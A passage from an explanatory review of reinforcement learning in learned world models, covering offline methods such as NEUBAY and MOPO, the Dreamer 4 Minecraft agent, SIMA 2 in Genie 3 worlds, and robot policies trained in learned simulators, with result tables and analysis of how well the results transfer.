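| Stop when disagreement exceeds | D4RL, 12 robot datasets | NeoRL, 9 robot datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum in the recordings | 80.1 | 64.7 |
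| 99.9% of the recordings | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99% of the recordings | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90% of the recordings | 22.5 | 16.7 |

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, which 10% of recorded steps exceed, a rollout that resembled the recordings would last only about 10 steps on average. At the 99th percentile, it would last about 100. The lower thresholds produced the same failure that Sims and colleagues had found, in which the critic's estimates were far above the returns the policy actually earned.

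NEUBAY is still cautious in some ways, although it uses no penalty. It stops using the models' predictions when the models disagree more than they do on the recorded data. It also trains on the recorded data itself, so its results don't come from imagined trajectories alone. Ni and colleagues recommend giving recorded transitions between 50% and 95% of the weight in training, and they observe that a large share keeps the agent from relying too much on the models.

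### The two-armed bandit

Ni and colleagues illustrate the case against penalties with a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent chooses between two levers each round. The first lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The recordings contain only pulls of the first lever, so nothing is known about the second. The agent then plays 100 rounds.

Models fitted to these recordings differed about ten times as much in their predictions for the second lever as for the first. With a large enough penalty for these differences, the agent never tries the second lever, however good it is, and averages 0.5 per round. Without a penalty, the agent learns to try the second lever briefly and then settle on whichever seems better.

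Suppose ten trial pulls are enough to tell which lever is better. If the second lever gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent without a penalty averages 0.90 per round, a gain of 0.40. If it gives a reward 10% of the time, the agent averages 0.46, a loss of 0.04. Trying the second lever is therefore worthwhile unless the agent has strong reasons to expect it to be bad.

This does test the agent on different environments, because Ni and colleagues varied the second lever's chance of giving a reward. But the test suits the agent without a penalty very well, because a bad pull loses at most one round's reward and the agent can always turn back, as in the corridor example.

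### Results on 33 datasets

In simulated robotics, NEUBAY was competitive overall but did not beat the best conservative methods on average. The tests included D4RL's three running and hopping robots; NeoRL; Adroit, in which a robot handles a pen, a door or a hammer; and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The comparison method on each benchmark is the conservative model-based one with the highest average.

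| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by quality, meaning the skill of the recorded behaviour, and by coverage, meaning how much variety the recordings contain. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

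This pattern makes sense because if the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it guarantees a poor result, so the agent has little to lose by trying something else. If the behaviour is fairly good but the recordings contain little else, most alternatives are worse and the models have little data on them. On the medium-quality Hopper dataset, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one.

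No single penalty worked everywhere, though. On the 12 D4RL robot datasets, a small penalty left the average almost unchanged, while the largest one tested lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. In AntMaze, even a small penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four mazes where NEUBAY had scored above zero. The leading method in AntMaze is also conservative, but it lowers the critic's estimates instead of penalising model disagreement, so the form of caution evidently matters as well as the amount.

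In the D4RL robot and NeoRL tasks, the policy's memory contributed less than one would expect from the bandit. Without it, the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and rose slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. Long rollouts explain far more of NEUBAY's success there than the ability to adapt during an episode does. But in the four AntMaze tasks, the score without memory was only 1.3.

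Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common practice in the field, and the compared methods were tuned the same way. A designer who can't run such tests will probably get lower scores. The best settings might also be different for a new task variation.

### How long rollouts fit with the theory

The safe-horizon result limits the discount factor, not the rollout length, so successful 512-step rollouts don't contradict it. The result concerns the policy's full discounted return in the model, which short rollouts are also used to estimate, by adding the critic's value at the end. If the critic's values were exact for the model, the expected target would be the same at every rollout length.

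Rollout length matters because of the trade-off that Gupta and Lee describe between the critic's errors and the model's. In an appendix, Ni and colleagues prove that the critic's error at the start of an H-step rollout is at most

δ₁γ^(H−1) + … + δ_H + γ^H ε,

where δ₁ to δ_H are the errors left by the individual updates, counting backwards from the end of the rollout, and ε is the critic's error at the last state. This limit compares the critic with the policy's true value *in the model*. The model's own errors come on top.

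The best rollout length depends on how quickly those errors grow. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout is wrong by 20. The predicted reward is wrong by 0.002 after one step, 0.004 after two, and so on, or by a tenth as much with a better model. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up as follows.

| Rollout length | Error from the critic | Error from the weaker model | Error from the better model |
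|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 19.0 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 64 steps | 10.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 512 steps | 0.1 | 19.1 | 1.9 |

With the weaker model, 64 steps gives the lowest total error of the three lengths, about 13 compared with about 19 for the other two. With the better model, 512 steps is best, with a total error of about 2. Janner and colleagues' results on Hopper are therefore compatible with NEUBAY's. MBPO used the same rollout length everywhere, while NEUBAY uses a more stable model and stops rollouts earlier where its models' predictions differ.

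Ni and colleagues' ADM-v2, another method from 2026, runs its model for entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. Its long rollouts helped most with a strong penalty, and very long ones could make the results worse when the penalty was light.

### New goals and altered physics

D4RL and NeoRL test a policy in the environment that produced its training data, with the same reward. A high score shows that the agent coped with gaps in the data, but not that it could handle a heavier robot or a new goal.

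Yu and colleagues ran two tests with a new goal. In the first, they took recordings of a HalfCheetah learning to run, replaced the rewards with ones for jumping while running, and trained a policy for the new goal. In the second, they did the same with a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead and now had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns.

| New goal | Best recorded episode | Best method without a model | MBPO | MOPO |
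|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump while running | 1,809 | 1,070 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Run at an angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

MOPO beat the best recorded episode on both tasks, so it had learned to do more than copy that episode. Its uncertainty penalty helped on both, and without it the robot almost completely failed to run at an angle. The results are encouraging for new goals, but the physics stayed the same, the designers supplied the new reward, and the recordings covered a whole training run instead of one finished policy.

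Ni and colleagues did not test NEUBAY on new goals of this kind, and it might do worse on them than its benchmark scores suggest. A new goal can lead the policy to places that the recordings barely cover, where the models soon disagree and the rollouts become short. The critic's estimate then regains most of its weight in the places where the critic has had the least training. A penalty or a pessimistic critic would protect the agent there, but might also keep it from reaching the goal.

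Changing the rollout length does little by itself when the physics is altered. If a robot never slipped in the recordings, a 5-step rollout and a 500-step one will both leave out slipping. As with MAPLE, the models will all agree about the floor in the recordings, so a method that stops or penalises rollouts when the models disagree will do neither.

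## A Minecraft agent trained entirely offline

In Minecraft, players dig, build and fight in a large world made of blocks. Finding a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 per second. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings. It found them in only 0.7% of test episodes. Stronger evidence of transfer comes from the steps before the diamond, where practice in a frozen world model made the agent clearly more successful in worlds it had never seen.

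### Three stages of training

The training data is 2,541 hours of human play that OpenAI collected for an earlier agent, VPT. It includes a log of every key press and mouse movement. In the first stage, one network learns to compress the video frames. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It turns random noise into a frame in four passes, while a typical diffusion model needs 64 or more. The two networks can therefore simulate the game on a single graphics chip at 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the real game.

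In the second stage, the transformer gains two more outputs, a policy that copies the human players and a reward predictor. Both receive a label for one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Hafner and colleagues keep the task label from influencing the predicted frames, because the model might otherwise learn that trees fall whenever the task is to chop wood, whatever the player does. Half of the training sequences show a player completing a task. The frame predictor doesn't learn from these sequences, because they might make it predict success too often.

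The third stage is reinforcement learning in imagination. Each rollout starts from a recorded stretch of play and continues with the policy's actions and the model's predicted frames. The reward predictor and a critic score the rollout. Only the policy and critic outputs change in this stage.

Freezing everything else keeps reinforcement learning from altering the transformer, which both simulates the game and supplies the features that the policy and the reward predictor read. Otherwise, predicted rewards might rise because the simulation had drifted, while the agent played no better. Designers can also avoid this drift by continuing to train the network on its original prediction tasks during reinforcement learning. Hafner and colleagues found that updating the whole network this way helped slightly but took more computation.

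A human player tested Dreamer 4's world model by trying 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The player completed five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model, partly because Oasis filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, so a cave may look different when the player returns. Inventory items also sometimes blur or change, which probably makes crafting harder to practise.

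### Staying close to human play

A frozen simulator goes wrong most often in the states that a changed policy visits, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes. Dreamer 4 limits this problem by penalising the policy for moving away from human play. The policy minimises

½ × mean of ln π(a|s) over D⁻ − ½ × mean of ln π(a|s) over D⁺ + 0.3 × mean of KL(π ‖ π₀).

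D⁺ contains the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the critic expected, and D⁻ contains the rest. The first two terms make the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. They don't depend on how much better or worse each step turned out, so a large false reward has no more influence than a small one. Either can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

The last term is the penalty. Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from the second stage, which imitates the human players, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

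KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)], summed over actions.

Suppose there are two possible actions and the human-like policy chooses one of them 1% of the time. If the new policy chooses it half the time, the divergence is 1.6. If the human-like policy instead chooses it once in a million times, the divergence is 6.2. If the two policies were swapped in the formula, the divergences would be 0.64 and 0.69, so the penalty for an action that humans almost never take would be hardly larger than the penalty for an uncommon one.

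The penalty makes the policy conservative without needing an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The model has had little chance to learn what an action does in situations where human players almost never took it, and the penalty keeps the policy from relying on such actions. But the penalty applies to each action separately, so many small departures from human play could still add up and lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. Hafner and colleagues don't report results without the penalty, so its contribution to Dreamer 4's success is unknown. The penalty could also hurt performance on a changed task if the right action is one that the recorded players had no reason to take.

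### From logs to diamonds

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, and the table shows the percentage in which it obtained each item. VPT copied human play from 270,000 hours of web video. The next three agents also learned only by copying human players, but one started from an untrained network, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's own world model.

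| Item | VPT | Copying, untrained network | Copying, Gemma 3 | Copying, world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
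| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| At least one diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agents in the last two columns share the same frozen transformer and differ only in the third stage of training, so comparing them isolates the effect of imagination. Practice in imagination raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. In successful episodes, it also cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It made almost no difference to the early items, which the copying agent already obtained nearly every time.

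The agent very rarely obtained a diamond. The 0.7% rate is based on seven successful episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Even when the agent made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, it obtained a diamond in only about one in 41 episodes.

Learning the world model helped even before the agent practised in it. Among the agents that only copied humans, starting from the world model instead of an untrained network raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. That gain is larger than the one from training in imagination, in line with MuZero's results in Procgen. Some of it may come from extra data, since the world model learned from all the recordings, while the agent that started from an untrained network learned only from the parts relevant to the tasks.

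The designers also supplied the agent's long-term plan, and the agent learned to carry out the individual steps. During the test, it received a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. The copying agent based on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task labels and 0.1% without them. Dreamer 4 has the same effective horizon as DreamerV3, about 17 seconds of play here, so a diamond 20 minutes away has almost no influence on its first actions.

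Differences in test rules affect comparisons between Dreamer 4 and other agents. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) points out that a player who dies in Dreamer 4's 60-minute episodes comes back to life and continues, whereas DreamerV3's episodes ended at the first death or after 30 minutes. That paper's agent, Mirror, practises in the real game. Under DreamerV3's rules, it made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of 128 episodes and found no diamonds. But an agent that finds diamonds in 0.7% of episodes would average fewer than one success in 128.

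Other approaches have since gone much further in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), the agents won by writing programs. But Dreamer 4 is more relevant here because its policy improved without interacting with the game.

### What is new about a new world

The agent was tested only in randomly generated worlds, whereas all its imagined trajectories had started in recorded ones. The higher success rate for iron pickaxes is therefore good evidence that behaviour learned only in a frozen model can transfer to new levels. This is consistent with IMAC's results in Procgen, though Minecraft is a much larger game and the tasks are far longer.

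As in Procgen, though, the new worlds come from the same generator as the recorded ones. Trees, ores and recipes work as before, and the 2,541 hours of play cover a great variety of terrain. If a game update changed the recipe for an iron pickaxe from three ingots to four, the frozen model would still produce pickaxes from three, and the agent would practise a recipe that no longer worked. Hafner and colleagues didn't test such a change. They also don't report how often the agent succeeds in the recorded worlds, so the size of the generalisation gap is unknown.

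### Learning what the keys do

Most internet video shows what happened but not which buttons anyone pressed. Hafner and colleagues tested how many action labels a world model needs by training it on all 2,541 hours of video while hiding most of the actions. Without labels, a model can still learn that a player facing a tree may chop it, walk round it or turn away, but it needs labels to learn which key leads to which outcome.

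Two scores measure how closely the model's predictions matched held-out video over 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. PSNR measures pixel errors, and SSIM compares local patterns of light and contrast. In the table, 0% is the score of a model trained with no action labels, and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

| Action labels | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
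| Only in the Overworld, tested in the Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

Labelling 4% of the video gave the model most of the accuracy gained from labelling all of it. The labelled hours were the first in the dataset, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random sample would have.

The last row covers a test in new surroundings. Normal play happens in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The model saw video from all three but received action labels only for the Overworld. Hafner and colleagues left out long free-play recordings, in which players might have brought blocks back from the Nether or the End. They inspected the Overworld data and found no footage of either place.

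So what the model learned about the effects of each key carried over to places that appeared only in its unlabelled video. But in an earlier experiment, a model trained without any video of the Nether made poor predictions there. Unlabelled video can therefore fill a gap in coverage, but only if it shows the new place.

Hafner and colleagues didn't test whether a *policy* trained in imagination would succeed in the Nether. Pressing forward moves the player forward in all three places, so a model can do well on average without knowing what is special about each. For example, beds explode when players try to sleep in them in the Nether. An error about this would barely affect the average image score, but it could kill an agent that had learned to sleep safely in the Overworld. The penalty for leaving human play would also be less reliable in the Nether, because the copied policy would have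 no examples of human actions there.

Other evidence supports treating prediction quality and task success as separate. Zhang (2026) found in *World-in-World* that visual quality alone didn't guarantee task success and that how well the model responded to actions mattered more. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) goes beyond image scores by training policies with offline reinforcement learning. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, these policies performed well with about a tenth of the action labels that ordinary methods needed. This shows that a policy can perform well with few action labels, but not that it can act in places where it had no labels.

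Some newer systems infer actions from the video itself. *OneLA* (2026) describes a model that learns a common set of action codes from unlabelled video of driving, robots, games and navigation, and links them to each system's real controls. According to *Action Forcing* (2026), codes learned without labels can be hard to interpret and change their meaning between contexts. If the same code meant "turn" in a forest and "step sideways" in a cave, a policy trained with it would make mistakes when the agent moved between them.

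In July 2026, a team backed by the company Reactor released an open reproduction of Dreamer 4's world model, according to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026). This may soon make the missing policy test easier to run outside Google.

### Agents in generated worlds

Dreamer 4's simulator covers one game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an interactive world from a text description or an image, so an agent could in principle use it to practise in almost any setting. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the company's SIMA Team placed an agent, also called SIMA 2, in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent is a version of the language model Gemini that plays 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. It had already learned from human players and from practice in several games.

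SIMA 2 could navigate to landmarks in realistic Genie 3 worlds without having practised there. The SIMA Team presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rates. SIMA 2 learned in existing games and then acted in an imagined world, which is the reverse of Dreamer 4's transfer.

A second experiment did train the agent in Genie 3. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 based on the video. The agent then trained on its scored attempts. It practised only in city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural scenes and included finding a red mushroom.

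This experiment measured transfer to new surroundings, but only from one set of generated worlds to another. If Genie 3 gets something wrong about how objects behave, the error can appear in both training and testing, and the scores won't reflect it. Gemini also provided both the training reward and the test score, so part of the improvement could come from behaviour that Gemini rates highly but that isn't more successful. The SIMA Team reduced this risk by adjusting the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos. The team didn't test whether practice in Genie 3 improved the agent in a real game, and it calls the experiment preliminary.

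The tasks were also mostly navigation. Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which are far too few controls for crafting a pickaxe.

SIMA 2's results in real games are stronger, but they don't come from training in a world model's imagined trajectories. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that wasn't in its training data, the agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After practising in the game itself and learning from the scores Gemini gave its attempts, it passed the threshold for success on all of them.

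*EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) provides better measurements, for robot policies trained in generated scenes that run in a conventional physics simulator. Increasing the number of training scenes from one to 50 raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 53.2% to 77.9%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes shrank from 41.1 to 2.6 percentage points, partly because success in familiar scenes fell from about 94% to 81%. In 240 trials with real robots, training in generated scenes raised success from 21.7% to 75.0%. These results support training in a wide variety of scenes, but the physics came from a simulator that people had programmed, so the policies never had to cope with a learned model's mistakes about how objects move.

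Google announced a successor, Genie 4, on 28 October 2026 (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills among the model's future applications. The page also shows a robotics demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and Genie 4 simulates the steps, but it gives no figures for transfer to a real robot. A session lasts about a minute, and objects can change or drift during it. That is long enough for the short rollouts that Dreamer agents use, but a diamond hunt takes about 20 minutes.

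## Robot policies trained and tested in learned simulators

Several research groups have trained robot policies in learned simulators and then run them on real robots. This training made the robots more successful at tasks for which the simulator had recordings. There is less evidence that it prepares robots for unseen objects, layouts or rooms, and the clearest gains in those cases come from using the simulator to produce demonstrations for the robot to copy. Learned simulators can also rank existing policies in roughly the right order before anyone runs them on hardware, but the ranking may be wrong for a policy trained to score well in the simulator.

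### Practice after imitation

Engineers usually start with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, often in short sequences called action chunks. They first train it to copy human demonstrations of a task. They then train a world model on recordings of the robot to predict either images or compressed states. The VLA practises in this world model by reinforcement learning, with a learned success signal as the reward. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first used such models to check or rank candidate actions and now also use them as complete training environments.

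A common learning rule is GRPO, in which the policy makes several imagined attempts from the same starting point and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely. If the success signal wrongly labels a near miss as a success, the near miss gets the same score as a real success, and the policy learns to repeat it.

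A policy trained this way first learned part of the task by copying people, so the relevant result is its gain over that starting policy. Even that gain can include the effect of real attempts the robot made during training.

### Learning from near misses

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai et al., 2026) found that existing video models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2, often showed a robot succeeding when a small error in its movements had made it miss the object. One likely reason is that most robot recordings are collected for imitation, so they mainly show successes.

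Liu and colleagues therefore trained Cosmos-Predict 2 on a mixture of successes and near misses. They began with 35,000 recordings from 23 simulated tasks, then added about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. They also added an output that predicts success from the internal representation the model uses to generate images.

To test the model, the researchers gave it the actions from 50 recorded attempts at each task and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. On a real robot arm, the success signal was right for 94% of cup-placing attempts and 78% of cube-pushing attempts. More than one in five rewards for the cube task would therefore have been wrong even on recorded behaviour, before reinforcement learning could exploit the model's errors.

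Training in this model still raised the real robot's success rate, by 23.4 percentage points for the cup and 13.3 points for the cube. Liu and colleagues then ran the improved policy on the robot, added its successes and near misses to the data, fine-tuned the world model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. After this second round, the total gains were 36.7 and 26.6 points. All four figures are close to multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 trials per task. If so, the smallest gain is only four extra successes and could easily be due to chance, but the largest is 11.

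The model is updated because the policy's mistakes change as it improves. After some practice, it may stop closing the gripper too early but start knocking the cup over with the robot's wrist, a mistake that almost no recording shows. If the old model predicts that the cup stays upright, further training will reinforce the mistake.

New recordings of the updated policy provide the correction that the offline agents in the DreamerV3 experiments lacked. Each round takes some real robot time, and the recordings correct the model only for the mistakes that the latest policy makes, so a new kind of cup could cause other mistakes.

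### How far ahead to imagine

World-VLA-Loop imagines whole attempts. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, instead run at most two action chunks from each recorded state, because errors in generated video accumulate. Such short rollouts seldom reach the end of a task, so a signal that only detects success would rarely be useful. RISE has a separate value model that estimates from an image how well the task is going. The score for an action chunk, known as its advantage, is

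average value of the predicted images − value of the current image.

If the current image has a value of 0.40 and the predicted images have an average value of 0.46, the advantage is 0.06. The policy learns which actions go with high and low advantages so that it can then produce the kind with the highest advantages.

Yang and colleagues tested RISE on three difficult real-world tasks. It beat earlier methods by about 35 percentage points at sorting bricks from a moving conveyor, 45 at packing a backpack and 35 at closing a box. These margins don't measure how much the imagined practice added, because they are not gains over RISE's own starting policy, which had already learned from demonstrations, real robot attempts and human corrections.

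Longer rollouts worked better in a system that predicts compressed states instead of images. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a frozen VLA proposes 50 movements, and a small second policy corrects them five at a time. The world model predicts the next state after each group of five, so a 50-step rollout takes only ten predictions. A success detector gives a reward of 1 if the predicted state looks like a completed task and 0 otherwise.

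Tang and colleagues compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps on LIBERO Long, a set of simulated tasks with several stages, and the policy improved with each increase. They suggest that a longer rollout is more likely to reach success from an early stage of the task. Part of the benefit may also arise because the method doesn't bootstrap, or add an estimate of later reward, at the end of a rollout. A rollout that stops just before success therefore gets the same final target of zero as one with no chance of success. This affects one in two predictions in a 10-step rollout, but only one in ten in a 50-step rollout. A method that bootstraps at the end might benefit less from longer rollouts. The experiment also doesn't show whether performance would keep improving beyond 50 steps.

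The longer rollouts depended on training the world model to continue from its own predictions. World models of this type usually learn only to predict one step ahead from real data, but Tang and colleagues trained theirs to do both. On held-out recordings, after 100 steps, images from a model trained only on one-step prediction had about nine times the squared pixel error of images from theirs. The starting policy succeeded in 52.0% of LIBERO Long trials. Success rose to 61.4% after training in the one-step model and to 71.2% after training in theirs.

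Imagination accounts for only part of such gains. Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, the policy's average success rate rose from 72.8% to 86.0%, but during training it also made 100 new attempts in the environment, which supplied starting states for the rollouts. A comparison policy with the same compressed states and number of attempts but no imagined rollouts reached about 79%, so roughly half of the 13-point gain came from imagination. On a real two-armed robot, the full method also did better than the starting policy at putting pens into a holder and plugging in a charger, with 20 trials per task.

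| Study | Recordings for each real task | Longest imagined rollout | Result on real robots | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 50 successes and 50 failures, plus new attempts after each round | A whole attempt | 23.4 and 13.3 points higher, then 36.7 and 26.6 | The starting policy |
| Yang and colleagues | Demonstrations, robot attempts and human corrections | Two action chunks | About 35, 45 and 35 points higher | Earlier methods |
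| Tang and colleagues | 400 robot recordings and 100 expert demonstrations, plus new attempts during training | 50 steps | Higher on both tasks | The starting policy |

In all three studies, the world model was trained on recordings of the same tasks on which the robot was later tested. The results show that behaviour practised in a world model can transfer to a real robot, which is hard to achieve when the task involves cameras and physical contact. They provide little evidence about how the same robot would handle a different cup or a cluttered table.

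### Unfamiliar places

*Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and Shen, 2026), a study of wheeled robots, comes closer to testing new surroundings. The researchers trained a model to estimate how close a sequence of movements would bring a robot to the place shown in a goal image. They used the model to label video with suitable actions, trained a policy to copy those labels, and then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model.

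The policy reached the goal in 66.7% of trials over six real scenarios, and two policies trained by imitation each reached it in 33.3%. If each scenario was tried once, that would be four successes against two. The real-world comparison doesn't include the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, so the gain from that stage is unknown. Wang, Gao and Shen also showed the robot reaching a goal indoors from several starting points, although the training data contained no indoor scenes. This is encouraging, but they give no success rate.

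Transfer may also be easier in navigation than in handling objects, because driving forward has much the same effect in a corridor as in a park, while grasping a mug and grasping a towel require different movements.

### Demonstrations made in the simulator

A learned simulator can also help train a policy without reinforcement learning. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had a person steer an imagined robot through a task, then trained a policy by imitation on the recorded actions and generated images. For each real task, they fitted the simulator to about 600 short episodes of play, which one person recorded in around six hours. Play data also improved predictions of failed grasps in the earlier robot coverage study.

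The table shows average scores over five tasks for policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the simulator and policies trained on 100 ordinary ones, using the same starting arrangements. Four of the tasks were on a real robot, with 10 trials per policy.

| Policy | Simulator demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| ACT | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 88.8 |

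Simulator demonstrations were about as good as ordinary ones for two of the policies, but noticeably worse for π0.5, a large pretrained vision-language-action model. The simulator saved robot time, but the policies were tested on familiar arrangements, so this experiment doesn't show whether the simulator can prepare a policy for new ones.

In *GeniWorld*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour learned only in a world model's imagined trajectories transfers to new task variations. They trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on 25 real demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as folding a towel and opening a drawer, all recorded on a clean table. They then used an image editor to change the first frame of a scene by moving the target, replacing it or adding clutter. From each edited frame, their world model generated a new demonstration, either by replaying recorded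 actions or by following a person's live control.

For each task, they produced 65 demonstrations with new positions and 65 with more varied changes, such as new objects and surroundings. The table shows the real robot's success rates when one or both sets were added to the 25 real demonstrations.

| Change at test time | New positions added | Varied scenes added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in a wider range of positions | 62.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
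| Clutter on the table | 38.8% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Unseen version of the object | 42.5% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Different lighting | 35.0% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

With the real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 37.5% of trials with new positions and 40.8% of trials overall. With both generated sets added, overall success rose to 69.0%. Some of this gain may come from having six times as many demonstrations. But the two sets were the same size, and each helped most with the changes it resembled, so the kind of variation also mattered.

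This is strong evidence that a world model can help a policy handle unfamiliar scenes, but someone had to anticipate the changes and edit them into the images. Image editing is also much better suited to changes in appearance and layout than to changes in physics. A mug full of sand can look the same as an empty one, so the model couldn't infer the extra weight from the edited image.

### Why a good video model doesn't guarantee a good policy

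GeniWorld's video model generalised to new scenes far better than a policy trained on the same kind of narrow data. In a simulated benchmark, Gu and colleagues trained the model on 2,250 episodes from clean scenes, then tested it in scenes with new objects, layouts and backgrounds. Its error on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, rose from 0.055 in clean scenes to 0.144 in new ones. The best of three earlier models had an error of 0.165 even in clean scenes.

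One reason is that GeniWorld's video model doesn't have to predict the arm's appearance from joint angles. Separate software uses the robot's shape to render each action as a picture of the moving arm, seen from the same camera, and the video model predicts how the objects respond. When Gu and colleagues gave the same video network the raw joint angles instead, its error was about 0.37 in both kinds of scene.

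The video model predicts what follows from a given arm movement, while the policy has the harder task of choosing the movement. Large video models are trained on footage of many cups, tables and drawers, but their general training data doesn't include the motor commands for a particular robot. If a separate network learns those commands from a few robot recordings, it may fail in a new kitchen even though the video model can generate video of the correct movement there.

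In *Action Images*, Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by having the video model generate actions as images. Three coloured spots, seen from several cameras, represent the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and the background shade of one colour shows how far the gripper is open. The model generates a video of the scene together with a video of the spots. Simple geometry then converts the spots back into movements.

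They tested the model on a real robot. The arm, objects and surroundings were all absent from the model's training data. The model succeeded in 45% of attempts to close a drawer, 40% to place a cup, 20% to pick up an unseen toy, 15% to pick up a tissue and 10% to close a box. The best competing policy averaged 5% over the five tasks. Two competitors were built on the same video model and trained on the same robot data but produced actions in other ways, and neither ever succeeded.

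The representation of actions matters a great deal, but the robot still failed about three quarters of the time. The test was unusually strict, because the model had to plan each whole attempt from the first images and couldn't correct itself partway through. The approach didn't use reinforcement learning in imagination, but it suggests why such learning might fail to transfer. A simulator could depict a new room correctly while the policy practising in it still outputs the wrong movements.

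### Ranking policies before deployment

Testing a robot policy takes time because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. A learned simulator could reduce this work if policies that do well in it also do well in reality.

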